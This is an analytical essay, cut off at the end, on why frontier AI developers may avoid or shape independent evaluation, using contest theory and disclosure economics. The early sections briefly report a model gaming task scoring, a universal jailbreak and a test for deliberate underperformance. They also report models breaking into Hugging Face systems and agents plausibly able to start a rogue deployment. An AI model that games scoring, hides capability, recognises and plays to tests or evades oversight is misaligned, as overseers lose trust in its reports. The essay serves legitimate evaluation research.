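# Why leading AI developers may avoid independent evaluation, and how to counter it

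## Who tests frontier AI models, and what a developer can refuse

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Customers, investors and governments rely on tests for much of what they know about how capable and dangerous these models are. The developer runs many of these tests itself. Others are independent evaluations, in which a body that the developer does not own, govern or direct tests a model or the company's practices. Apart from some legal duties, the developer decides how much independent evaluation to allow, and a company that people already regard as the leader may have reasons to allow little.

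### What the tests are for

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and people use them to rank models. The tester runs the model on a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark) and scores the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, expresses some of its scores as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that METR predicts the model will complete with a given reliability.

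Such numbers depend heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR's measurement of the model GPT-5.4, which was initially roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Results also depend on how many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) the model can use. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit on its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

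In a head-to-head comparison, evaluators run rival models on the same tasks under the same conditions and publish the results together. Equal conditions can be hard to arrange. A model works on long tasks through a harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. A shared harness makes scores comparable, but it can understate the ability of a model that does better with a feature the harness lacks. So a developer that objects to a comparison may have a sound technical complaint, and outsiders will often struggle to tell it from an excuse.

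Safety tests look for dangerous abilities or failing safeguards. A tester might check whether a model can help someone break into a network, or whether an attacker can get past the filters meant to prevent this. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Capability and safety tests can share the same tasks, so a high hacking score that helps promote a model in a ranking can also be evidence of danger in a risk report.

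Auditors examine the company as well as the model, including how it guards its systems against theft, how its staff use models internally, and who decides that a model is safe to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, which ends in an assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust, and places the best current practice in AI at the lowest level. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

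### Who does the testing

Developers' in-house teams do the main risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal staff first assess a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them. Developers "may engage" outside assessors to supplement this work, at the time and in the depth most likely to yield a useful result.

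Contractors and individual specialists do the work a client requests. OpenAI has experts try a model on real tasks from their own fields and uses what they report in its assessment. Commercial firms also build tests to order, which can be expensive. EquiStamp, for example, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, which would need unpublished software flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), EquiStamp's chief executive put the price of one such flaw at $50,000 to $100,000.

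Developers also admit some outside evaluators by agreement. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access and tokens. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme, meaning covertly work against the people overseeing them. Some of these bodies now provide embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI with narrower access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in all, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of what its chief executive pledged.

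The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, proposes conditions for the independence of evaluators who work at a developer's invitation. The signatories ask that the developer neither own nor govern the evaluator, and that the evaluator have no other significant business with the developer, take no payment that depends on its findings, and keep full editorial control. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering result. An evaluator can easily meet the ownership condition and still fall well short of the others.

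Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Despite their official status, the institutes still need developers to give them access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that the UK institute worked from an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. The evaluators could publish independently, but only after Anthropic had reviewed the text and possibly redacted it.

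Finally, anyone can test a model through the public product. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessment happens this way. It needs no contract, but it may carry some legal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection ("safe harbors") for third-party evaluators.

### The five choices

A developer can control up to five aspects of its own evaluation: whether anyone tests its models, who does the testing, what access and timing the testers get, which rivals and benchmarks are included, and what the public gets to read. It controls all five when its in-house team does the testing, but very few when the tester is an outsider with an account. Most of the interesting cases fall between these two, with terms set by private contracts that the public rarely sees.

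A developer can sometimes withdraw from an evaluation late in the process. In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

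The developer usually chooses the tester as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic itself judges whether an evaluator meets them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that experts are concerned about this at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators that want to be invited back have a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

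Limited access and time can restrict how much a willing tester finds out. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testers, under a usage cap that they reach before they can complete a large evaluation. A developer would create the same conditions whether it was rushing a release or hiding something.

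A developer can influence which rivals and benchmarks it is compared against without explicitly refusing anything. In an early 2026 exercise, METR had access to models from four leading companies during the same month, which is about as good an opportunity for comparison as an outsider gets. Yet METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety," and nothing in its account suggests that any company asked it to. It reports these efforts in the same passage as other judgement calls affected by its need for good working relationships, such as its reluctance to contest redactions.

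The last of the five is what the public reads. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could tell readers that material had been redacted and which findings relied on that material. During 2026, people began to dispute how much control of this kind a developer should have.

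### Why consent matters more before release

Once a model is on sale, its developer cannot easily stop customers from benchmarking it and publishing the score next to a rival's. Testing the public product has limits, though. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had reason to expect that a high score might block its deployment. The model answered correctly anyway, which was reassuring. But the evaluators could also read its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps, and these gave a reason for caution that the answers alone did not show. In 52% of samples from this condition, the evaluators found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition.

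Before a model is released, outsiders usually cannot run it unless the developer agrees. A bad test result is most useful during this period, because the company can still fix the model or hold it back. Bommasani and colleagues list pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information.

Some models stay inside the company for a long time, and some may never have a general release. Staff can still use them for the company's own software and research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise inside the company, long before any release. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo argues that testing the finished version could not have caught a problem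 that arose so much earlier.

METR could not have done its early-2026 exercise from a customer account. With the four companies' consent, it used their best internal models, including the raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have made it hard to shut down.

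### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

Status here means the standing that customers, investors, staff and governments grant a company, which may differ from its measured quality. The hypothesis is that a leading developer will refuse a test it does not control, or use the five choices to shape the test, because a good result would add little to its status while a bad one could lower it a great deal.

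This hypothesis is too easy to confirm as stated, because every test that needs a developer's cooperation comes with terms, and a determined reader can find "shaping" in any of them. It becomes testable only as a claim about how resistance varies with status. Companies with more status should resist uncontrolled tests more than companies with less, and a company should become choosier as its status rises. If challengers refuse just as often as leaders, something they share, such as the cost of testing or the fear of leaks, is the better explanation.

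A leader giving up choices it could have kept would also count against the hypothesis, and there is already some evidence of this. The four companies in METR's exercise had no right to approve its final industry-level report, whereas some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The hypothesis would have even more trouble explaining a developer that let a direct competitor test its models, since few testers have more to gain from a bad result. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had nearly agreed to such an arrangement. The deal might not be completed, and a safety test between rivals need not produce a ranking. Still, a company that cared only about guarding its position would have had little reason to enter the talks.

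Another way to check whether developers are protecting their status or their trade secrets is to look at what they hold back. A company protecting its status would likely remove embarrassing findings, while one protecting its trade secrets would likely remove anything that could help a competitor, flattering or not. Outsiders can seldom see enough of the removed material to tell which motive applies, but the evaluator who wrote it can.

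The premise that a leading developer has little to gain from a test it does not control might also be wrong. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage, especially with governments and regulated industries, because without audits a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. If that advantage is large, we would expect leaders to sometimes ask for such a test.

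## Why a leader can lose more from a contest than a challenger

The hypothesis depends on lopsided stakes: a leader has little to gain from a comparison and a lot to lose. A simple decision rule shows how much this can explain. Suppose that winning a comparison raises a company's standing by g and losing lowers it by l. Refusing to take part lowers it by r, the cost of refusal. If the company puts its chance of winning at p, entering changes its standing by pg − (1 − p)l on average, while refusing changes it by −r. Entering is the better choice when

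p > (l − r) / (g + l)

The numbers in the table are only an illustration.

| Company | Gain from winning (g) | Loss from losing (l) | Cost of refusal (r) | Chance of winning it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 10 | 2 | 1 | about 8% |
| Leader | 2 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Leader, with costly refusal | 2 | 10 | 7 | 25% |
| Leader, when refusing is as bad as losing | 2 | 10 | 10 | any chance at all |

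If the penalty for refusing is 1, the leader could do better by staying out even when it is twice as likely to win as to lose. The challenger should enter even if it expects to lose ten times out of eleven.

The sum g + l is the victory premium, the difference in future value between winning and losing. It is 12 for both companies, so they have the same amount at stake overall. The leader is more cautious because it already holds most of what a winner would get, while the challenger holds very little of it.

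Raising the penalty for refusing, r, changes the leader's choice even if its model stays the same. When r goes from 1 to 7, the leader will enter contests it expects to lose. At 10 it always enters, because refusing hurts it as much as losing and it might win. The rule uses a fixed r, but in practice r depends on what customers, investors and governments conclude when a company declines.

However, a company's standing presumably already reflects what people expect of it. Suppose customers think the leader would win five comparisons out of six, and value it accordingly. Its standing is then five-sixths of the way from a loser's to a winner's, as it is when g is 2 and l is 10. If the leader loses nothing by refusing, it needs a 10/12 chance of winning to justify entering, which is also five-sixths. So it should enter if it is better than people think and stay out if it is worse. A leader that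 people rate correctly has no reason to refuse, and even a small loss from refusing gives it a reason to take part.

Lopsided stakes alone therefore can't explain why a leader avoids a contest. People must also overrate the leader, or the leader must dislike risk or lose more from a defeat than it would from a fair correction of its reputation. For example, if the leader lost 20 instead of 10 from a defeat, it would need about an 86% chance of winning to take part, and even a correctly rated leader would stay out.

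### Do high-status losers pay extra?

There is some evidence from outside AI that leaders do lose more. Graffin, Bundy and colleagues (2013), in *Falls from Grace and the Hazards of High Status*, studied the British expenses scandal of 2009, in which confidential claims by members of Parliament unexpectedly became public. This let the researchers test whether prominent people fall because they misbehave more or because others punish them more for the same behaviour. High-status members were no more likely to abuse the system. But the press and voters targeted them more for inappropriate claims, and those with high levels of such claims were more likely to leave Parliament than ordinary members with similar records.

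Something similar seems to happen to companies. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, examined US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that the market penalised highly reputed carmakers more. The penalty was milder for companies with few equally reputed substitutes or a focused product identity. A leading AI developer with several close rivals would lack the first of these protections.

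Both studies concern misconduct or defects, so they are better evidence about failing a safety test than about coming second in a capability ranking. The parliamentary study also found that high-status members untouched by the scandal were far more likely to keep their seats than lower-status ones, which counts against the hypothesis. When a whole group is under suspicion, a clean result may benefit a leader a good deal, which would make g larger than the hypothesis supposes.

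### From quality to a chance of winning

The decision rule takes the chance of winning as given. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend effort competing for a prize, tries to explain what determines that chance. Its basic tool is the contest success function, which *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) defines as the mapping from contestants' efforts to their probabilities of winning. In the most common family of these functions, each contestant's effort produces merit, and their chance of winning is their merit divided by the total merit of all contestants.

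The economist Gordon Tullock's version calculates merit by raising effort to a power. The higher the exponent, the more reliably the contest rewards effort. For AI comparisons, it makes sense to treat "effort" as the quality of the model that a developer enters. If a leader's model is twice as good as its only rival's, the leader wins 59% of the time with an exponent of one half, which describes a very noisy test, 67% with an exponent of 1, and 80% with an exponent of 2. A leader that needs a 75% chance of winning would enter only the most reliable of these tests.

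Yu's more general form also allows biases. A contestant's effort may get extra weight, or the contestant may have a head start, which is merit it receives without effort. A developer that picks the benchmark or the rivals can be thought of as having such a bias in its favor. Against an equally good competitor on neutral terms, the leader has a 50% chance of winning and stays out. If it can choose tasks that give its merit four times the weight, its chance rises to 80% and it enters. So a leader may refuse one test and shape another for the same reason, and taking part in many comparisons doesn't necessarily mean it is taking many risks.

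### A champion choosing an opponent

*Incentives and Strategic Behavior of Professional Boxers* (2021), by Akin, Issabayev and Rizvanoghlu, applies these ideas to boxing, where the higher-ranked boxer can usually choose among challengers. The paper's model has three stages.

The champion first chooses an opponent, described by a number α between 0 and 1, where 1 means the champion's equal and a value near 0 means a weak unknown. Next, the two boxers bargain over the purse, which is larger for a more popular opponent. Each keeps his share whether he wins or loses. Finally, each boxer decides how hard to prepare. Preparation is costly and doesn't increase what he earns from the current fight. Its only benefit is a better chance of collecting his victory premium, written V_c for the champion and V_o for the opponent.

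If the champion's effort is e_c and the opponent's is e_o, the champion wins with probability

e_c / (e_c + αe_o)

Each boxer raises his effort until the last unit costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth to him. When both do this, their efforts end up in the same ratio as their victory premiums, so that e_c/e_o = V_c/V_o. Putting that ratio into the success function gives the champion's chance of winning:

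V_c / (V_c + αV_o)

A champion who plans ahead knows this before he chooses an opponent. A stronger opponent earns him more money now but makes him less likely to earn the premium later.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose V_c is 12 and V_o is 6, a fight against an opponent with α = 0.5 has a purse of 18, and a fight against an equal has a purse of 30. If neither boxer's alternatives affect the bargaining, the champion in the model gets two-thirds of the smaller purse and half of the larger one.

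| | Weaker opponent (α = 0.5) | Equal opponent (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Champion's part of the purse | 12 | 15 |
| Champion's chance of winning | 80% | 67% |
| Expected premium (V_c = 12, V_o = 6) | 9.6 | 8 |
| Total | 21.6 | **23** |
| Expected premium after both premiums double | 19.2 | 16 |
| Total after doubling | **31.2** | 31 |

At first the champion prefers to face his equal, because the extra 3 in purse money exceeds the 1.6 he loses in expected premium. Doubling both victory premiums doesn't change his chances of winning, which depend only on their ratio. But it doubles the expected loss from facing his equal to 3.2, while the extra purse money is still 3, so he now prefers the weaker opponent. If he could choose any opponent on the scale, he would move from α = 1 to about 0.58.

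The model's main lesson for the hypothesis is that higher stakes can lead a champion to avoid a strong opponent even when his chance of winning hasn't changed. Akin and colleagues prove that raising either the champion's premium or the opponent's alone leads the champion to choose someone weaker. Their formula for his choice leaves out the cost of preparation. Subtracting that cost makes the strong opponent even less attractive, because a harder fight takes more preparation, but it doesn't change which opponent he prefers in the example.

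Unlike boxers, developers usually aren't paid to appear on a leaderboard. Without a purse, the champion in this model would always pick the weakest opponent available. A developer might still get publicity from a big comparison, but that publicity would have to replace the purse as the incentive to face a stronger opponent.

The model also assumes that the champion will fight somebody, so it explains his choice of opponent better than his decision to fight. Under this assumption, a champion with better alternatives chooses a *stronger* opponent, because the alternatives help him bargain for a larger share of a large purse. Under the decision rule, however, a company that loses little by refusing is more likely to stay out. The results differ because the boxer uses his alternatives as bargaining power, whereas a developer deciding whether to enter a benchmark usually has no purse to bargain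 over.

### The champion who accepts and the newcomer who doesn't

In the published version of the paper, Akin and colleagues (2023) report that an older champion ready to cash in his reputation tends to choose a stronger opponent and put in little effort, while a young rising star prefers weaker opponents. This complicates the hypothesis considerably. Few of the older champion's future earnings depend on the next result, so his victory premium is close to zero and he chooses his opponent for the purse, whereas the rising star is protecting a long and valuable future.

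So the future value at risk drives avoidance, and this doesn't always go with rank. A leading developer that expected to lose its lead soon might agree to a comparison it would once have refused. A young company whose investors are paying for its promise might have a great deal to lose from an early defeat, even if it has little status among customers. Not every challenger, then, has the small l of the one in the decision rule. Comparing how famous and obscure companies behave is therefore a rough test of the hypothesis. A better test would compare companies by how much of their future value the next result could change.

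Another limit that Akin and colleagues list is their assumption that the champion's victory premium doesn't depend on whom he beats. They point out that defeating another champion would raise it. If customers give more credit for beating a respected rival, g grows with the opponent's strength and leaders should be less choosy. They also use the same number for an opponent's popularity and his strength, although they know that the two can differ. A strong but little-known rival is the worst opponent for a leader, since the risk is high and few people are watching. On this reasoning, leading developers should be especially unwilling to compare themselves with obscure companies that have very good models.

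Newcomers have their own reasons to stay quiet. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2018) models a contest between an incumbent whose talent everyone knows and a newcomer whose talent is private. Before they compete, the newcomer can spend resources to reveal how good he is. He wants the incumbent to try less hard, but whether revealing his talent achieves that depends on how close the two are in ability. A contestant tries hardest against an equal, because there is little need to try hard against someone much weaker and little chance of beating someone much stronger.

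In the model, talent means a low cost of effort. Suppose the newcomer's cost is either 1 or 2, and the incumbent's is 1.2. The incumbent would put in 0.207 units of effort if she knew the newcomer was the talented type, and 0.195 if she knew he was the weak type. The talented newcomer is better than the incumbent, yet he gains nothing by proving it, because she would only work harder. If the incumbent's cost is 1.6, she would instead put in 0.148 against the talented type and 0.154 against the weak one, so the talented newcomer benefits from proving his talent. With these two types, the switch happens when the incumbent's cost reaches about 1.41, the square root of 1 × 2. Denter and colleagues call this the "Law of Exceptionalism", meaning that the newcomer benefits from proving his talent only if he is better than the incumbent by a wide margin.

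More surprisingly, the incumbent also gains when an exceptional newcomer reveals his ability, because she stops wasting effort on a contest she will probably lose. An incumbent AI developer might therefore welcome a test that showed a rival to be far ahead, if it could then put its money into something else. That seems unlikely for a company whose status depends on being first. In Denter and colleagues' model, only the rival sees the newcomer's signal. An AI challenger that publishes a benchmark score is mostly addressing customers and investors, who may reward it for being nearly as good as the leader. A good score can both bring it business and provoke the leader, but the model covers only the provocation.

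### What should happen if the hypothesis is right

Together, the decision rule and the contest models specify when a leader should avoid comparison, so the hypothesis can be checked against events.

Leaders are likely to avoid contests more as races get closer. A leader that needs a 75% chance of winning will enter when its chance is 95% and decline when it is 60%. Public rankings suggest that races have become closer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two AI models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top-rated model's lead shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just due to the same few companies releasing more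 models.

Close contests may even make favourites perform worse. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 professional darts matches. Darts suits the question because one player's throws don't physically affect the other's and the draw pairs players partly at random. Standard theory predicts that both players slacken when the gap in ability is wide. Underdogs did do worse, by about 0.75 points per three darts for each standard deviation of extra gap, but favourites did slightly better with a wider gap and so slightly worse in close matches. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites in close matches may choke under pressure or fear the regret of losing to a weaker player. AI models don't get nervous, so choking has no obvious counterpart in AI evaluation. Anticipated regret might have one, because the executives who decide whether to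 enter would have to answer for a defeat.

Noise should also deter leaders and attract weak challengers. If a challenger's model is half as good as the leader's, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 41% when Tullock's exponent falls from 2 to one half. AI rankings appear quite noisy near the top. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), Hays, Li and colleagues report that the first-ranked model on the same site, now called Arena, beat the 20th only 58% of the time. The site typically collects between tens and hundreds of votes for each pair of models, though each model gets thousands in all. A model that users prefer to a rival 51% of the time would still lose a poll of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time.

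But noise deters a leader only if a bad result counts against it. Hays and colleagues assume that a developer benefits from having the top model on some leaderboard and loses nothing when its other models rank poorly. Under that assumption, each additional entry is another chance to rank first, so noise gives developers a reason to enter more models. The prediction should therefore hold best for one-off comparisons of flagship models, where a developer can't hide a bad result among several good ones.

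The rewards matter as much as how close the contest is. Leaders should be more likely to avoid comparisons when the winner takes most of the benefit. In the decision rule, spreading the rewards more evenly shrinks both g and l. If they fall from 2 and 10 to 0.2 and 1, while the loss from refusing stays at 1, the leader always enters because losing is no worse than refusing. If they double instead, the leader needs about a 79% chance of winning to enter. Doubling the victory premiums in boxing has the same effect.

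The two papers on AI rankings make different assumptions about how much a developer loses by slipping from first place to second. Hays and colleagues assume that only first place is rewarded, although there can be many leaderboards, such as one for cheap models and another for models that anyone can download. Raman and colleagues assume that developers want to win as many pairwise comparisons as possible, so they lose only a little by slipping to second. The avoidance hypothesis depends on something like the sharp drop in Hays and colleagues' model, because a leader who would lose little by coming second has much less reason to fear a close comparison.

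Usage data suggest that the rewards have become more evenly spread. Raman and colleagues examined OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. They calculated the "effective number" of developers, which is the number of equal-sized developers that would give the same concentration. It rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The service covers only part of the market, and usage isn't the same as status. But if the wider market has moved the same way, more widely shared rewards should have made leaders less reluctant to be evaluated, while closer races should have made them more reluctant. In that case, a general rise or fall in avoidance since 2024 would be weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. Comparing companies or tests during the same period would be more informative.

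Raman and colleagues also found that some developers have lasting strengths. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and task category they tracked, the developer's score was either above expectations every quarter or below them every quarter. Cohere, for example, did better than expected in creative writing. A developer with such a strength can seek comparisons that feature it, so it may welcome some benchmarks while evading others.

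Finally, avoidance should vanish when the leader is sure to win, because it then gains g by entering and still loses r by refusing. This would fit the chipmaker Nvidia's willingness to enter industry benchmarks. The hypothesis is also easiest to disprove in this case, since a developer that refuses a comparison it would clearly have won must have a motive other than fear of losing. But the developer's own tests give it a better idea of its chances than outsiders have, so it may have reason to fear losing a comparison that they expect it to win.

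### Tests without a winner

Much of this fits safety testing badly, because a contest has a winner, whereas every developer might pass a safety test, or none might. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, studied contests in which competitors must reach a minimum standard to get a prize. If everyone who passes gets the same prize, there is effectively no competition, and each competitor cares only about the standard. Similarly, in a pass/fail safety test, a rival's score doesn't affect whether a developer passes, so the prediction about close races no longer applies.

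The decision rule still applies, with p as the chance of passing a safety test. The case for refusing may even be stronger than in a capability contest. If customers already assume that a respected company's product is safe, passing adds almost nothing to the company's reputation, while failing could damage it as a recall damages a respected carmaker's. The prediction about noise also holds, since a safe model can fail an unreliable test.

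Publishing results side by side can turn a safety test back into a contest. The Future of Life Institute does this when it grades AI companies against one another. METR, by contrast, took care not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its early-2026 exercise. By this reasoning, that made the exercise less informative for customers but easier for a leader to join.

Tests for dangerous abilities differ from the boxing model in a more basic way. A stronger boxer is more likely to win, but a more capable model is more likely to be found able to help someone break into a network. The most capable developer may therefore have the worst chance of a reassuring result, and may resist the test for that reason even if it doesn't care about status. Because the most capable developers also tend to have the most status, the two motives are hard to tell apart by looking at leaders alone. A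 better test would compare a highly capable developer that few people have heard of with a famous one whose models have fallen behind. The famous developer should resist more if the motive is status, while the obscure one should resist more if the motive is fear of revealing dangerous abilities.

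## Why silence is not always punished

How much refusing evaluation hurts a company, r in the decision rule, depends largely on what people conclude from its silence. According to a famous argument in economics, they will conclude the worst. If they reliably did, refusing a test would hurt a good company about as much as failing it, and leading developers would have little reason to avoid evaluation.

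### The unraveling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across companies, and that customers value each company at the quality they expect it to have. If every company stays silent, customers value them all at 50, so every company above 50 gains by disclosing its quality. The companies still silent then average 25, so customers value them at 25 and those above 25 disclose. The average then falls to 12.5, and so on, until only the worst company has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling.

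It needs several conditions:

- The company knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost.
- Customers know that the company has a result, and notice when it is missing.
- They understand what the result measures and will pay more for a better one.
- They work out which companies would choose to stay silent.
- They have no other information about the company's quality.

Relaxing these conditions can stop the chain partway. If disclosing is as bad for a company as losing 10 points, for example, every company below 20 stays silent. A company at exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way, because the silent companies are worth 10 on average.

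Now suppose disclosure is free, but a share n of customers draws no conclusion from silence and goes on reading it as 50. The other customers correctly work out that silent companies lie between 0 and some cutoff t, and value them at t/2. A company at the cutoff does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so

t = 50n + (1 − n)t/2

which gives t = 100n/(1 + n). If n is one half, every company below 33 stays silent. If n is a tenth, the cutoff is only 9.

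Even if all customers are this naive, the cutoff rises no higher than 50. Naive customers therefore explain why weak companies stay silent, but not why strong ones do. For example, before the US made nutrition labels compulsory, many low-fat salad dressings had them and most fattier dressings didn't (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016, *Incomplete Disclosure*).

High status can make silence less damaging to a company, but only if the company is worse than customers think. Suppose customers are sure a leader's quality is between 60 and 100, and half of them take its silence to mean a quality of 80, the middle of that range. The same calculation now gives a cutoff of 73, so a leader of quality 70 stays silent, while an unknown company of the same quality discloses.

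In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, could choose whether to show private information to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct.

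A programmer who buys access to a coding model finds out fairly quickly whether it is any good, but hardly anyone learns from experience whether a model's safeguards would stop a rare and serious attack. If the laboratory result about feedback carries over to AI, silence about safety should hurt a developer less than silence about capability.

### Why the best might stay silent too

Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, offer a different explanation, which predicts that the strongest as well as the weakest stay silent. In what they call countersignaling, the strongest withhold a favourable signal because their reputations are already good enough without it.

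Their example is a job interview. Strong candidates are worth 900 to an employer, middling ones 700 and weak ones 400, and there are as many strong candidates as weak ones. Both strong and middling candidates had good school grades because the grading was lenient. Each candidate must decide whether to mention her grades. The employer will also get a reference from her former boss, which is always good for strong candidates, always bad for weak ones, and equally likely to be good or bad for middling ones.

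Suppose the employer believes that only middling candidates mention their grades. The table shows what each candidate can then expect.

| Candidate | Mentions good grades | Stays silent, reliable reference | Stays silent, reference wrong a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 700 | **900** | **712.5** |
| Middling | **700** | 650 | 650 |
| Weak | 700, minus the cost of lying | **400** | **587.5** |

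The middling candidate mentions her grades because staying silent could make her look either strong or weak. The strong candidate can safely stay silent because she can count on her reference, and mentioning her grades would only make her look middling. The weak candidate also stays silent, as long as lying costs her at least 300. Everyone's behaviour then matches what the employer believed.

The countersignal works only if the reference is accurate enough. In the last column, where the reference misleads the employer about a quarter of strong and weak candidates, the strong candidate gains only 12.5 by staying silent. By the same calculation, once the error rate passes about 28%, she does better to mention her grades, and the countersignal fails. It also fails if candidates know what the reference will contain, because the usual disclosure game then applies.

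The grades also have to be a crude measure. If good grades were so hard to get that middling candidates gave up on them, a strong candidate could no longer stand out by staying silent and would have to show her grades. Making a test harder can therefore lead the strongest candidates to use it again.

Feltovich and colleagues tested this on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Strong players even got a small bonus for choosing a good grade. The second signal, a test score, was random in one version of the game and informative in the other. At first, strong players chose the good grade 47 times out of 48 in both versions. By the twelfth round, 11 of 12 still did so when the score was random, but only 7 of 16 when it was informative.

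Middling players also chose good grades less often in the informative version, and by its final round the difference between them and the strong players wasn't statistically significant. The experiment suggests that people can learn to countersignal, but it didn't test whether an audience would understand them, because a computer played the employers and paid wages based on what each group of players was really worth.

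### Restaurants that hid good grades

Restaurant grading in Maricopa County, Arizona, came close to meeting the conditions for unraveling. From October 2011 the county let restaurants choose whether to disclose their hygiene grades, whereas Los Angeles County makes restaurants post them. An inspector arrived unannounced and asked, before starting, whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade posted online. If the manager declined, the county's website showed "not participating" instead of a grade. The site still listed every violation, so a determined customer could work out the letter.

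Bederson and colleagues studied these inspections up to March 2013 and found that only 58% led to a posted grade. Restaurants posted 66% of As, 49% of Bs and 30% of Cs and Ds. This is broadly what the usual theory predicts when posting is slightly inconvenient. But among restaurants that earned an A at their latest inspection, 60% of those with no violations posted it, compared with 67% of those with a few minor violations.

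Countersignaling requires a second source of information about quality, which here was probably the review site Yelp. Among A-grade restaurants listed there, 46% of those that hid their grade were popular (more than 60 reviews), compared with 22.5% of those that posted it. Spotless restaurants were especially unlikely to post their grade if they had good reviews. B-grade restaurants showed no such pattern, which counts against the simpler explanation that well-reviewed restaurants didn't need to post a grade.

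Restaurants had to decide before the inspection whether to post their grade, so the study also tested whether they were afraid of a bad result. Restaurants with more erratic records were no less likely to post. Restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were more likely to post again, although a cautious owner might have stopped posting to avoid showing a lower grade.

Countersignaling therefore seems real but small in this case, and most spotless restaurants still posted their grades. The gap in posting rates between spotless and slightly flawed A restaurants was 7 percentage points, or about 5 after statistical adjustment, whereas the gap between A and B restaurants was 17.

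Silence was also only a weak sign of a poor grade, and it did not justify assuming the worst. Of the inspections without a posted grade, 49% would have earned an A. Together with the posting rates, this implies that about 61% of all inspections earned an A. A customer who saw "not participating" should have lowered her estimate of the chance of an A only from 61% to 49%.

### Business schools that didn't mention their rank

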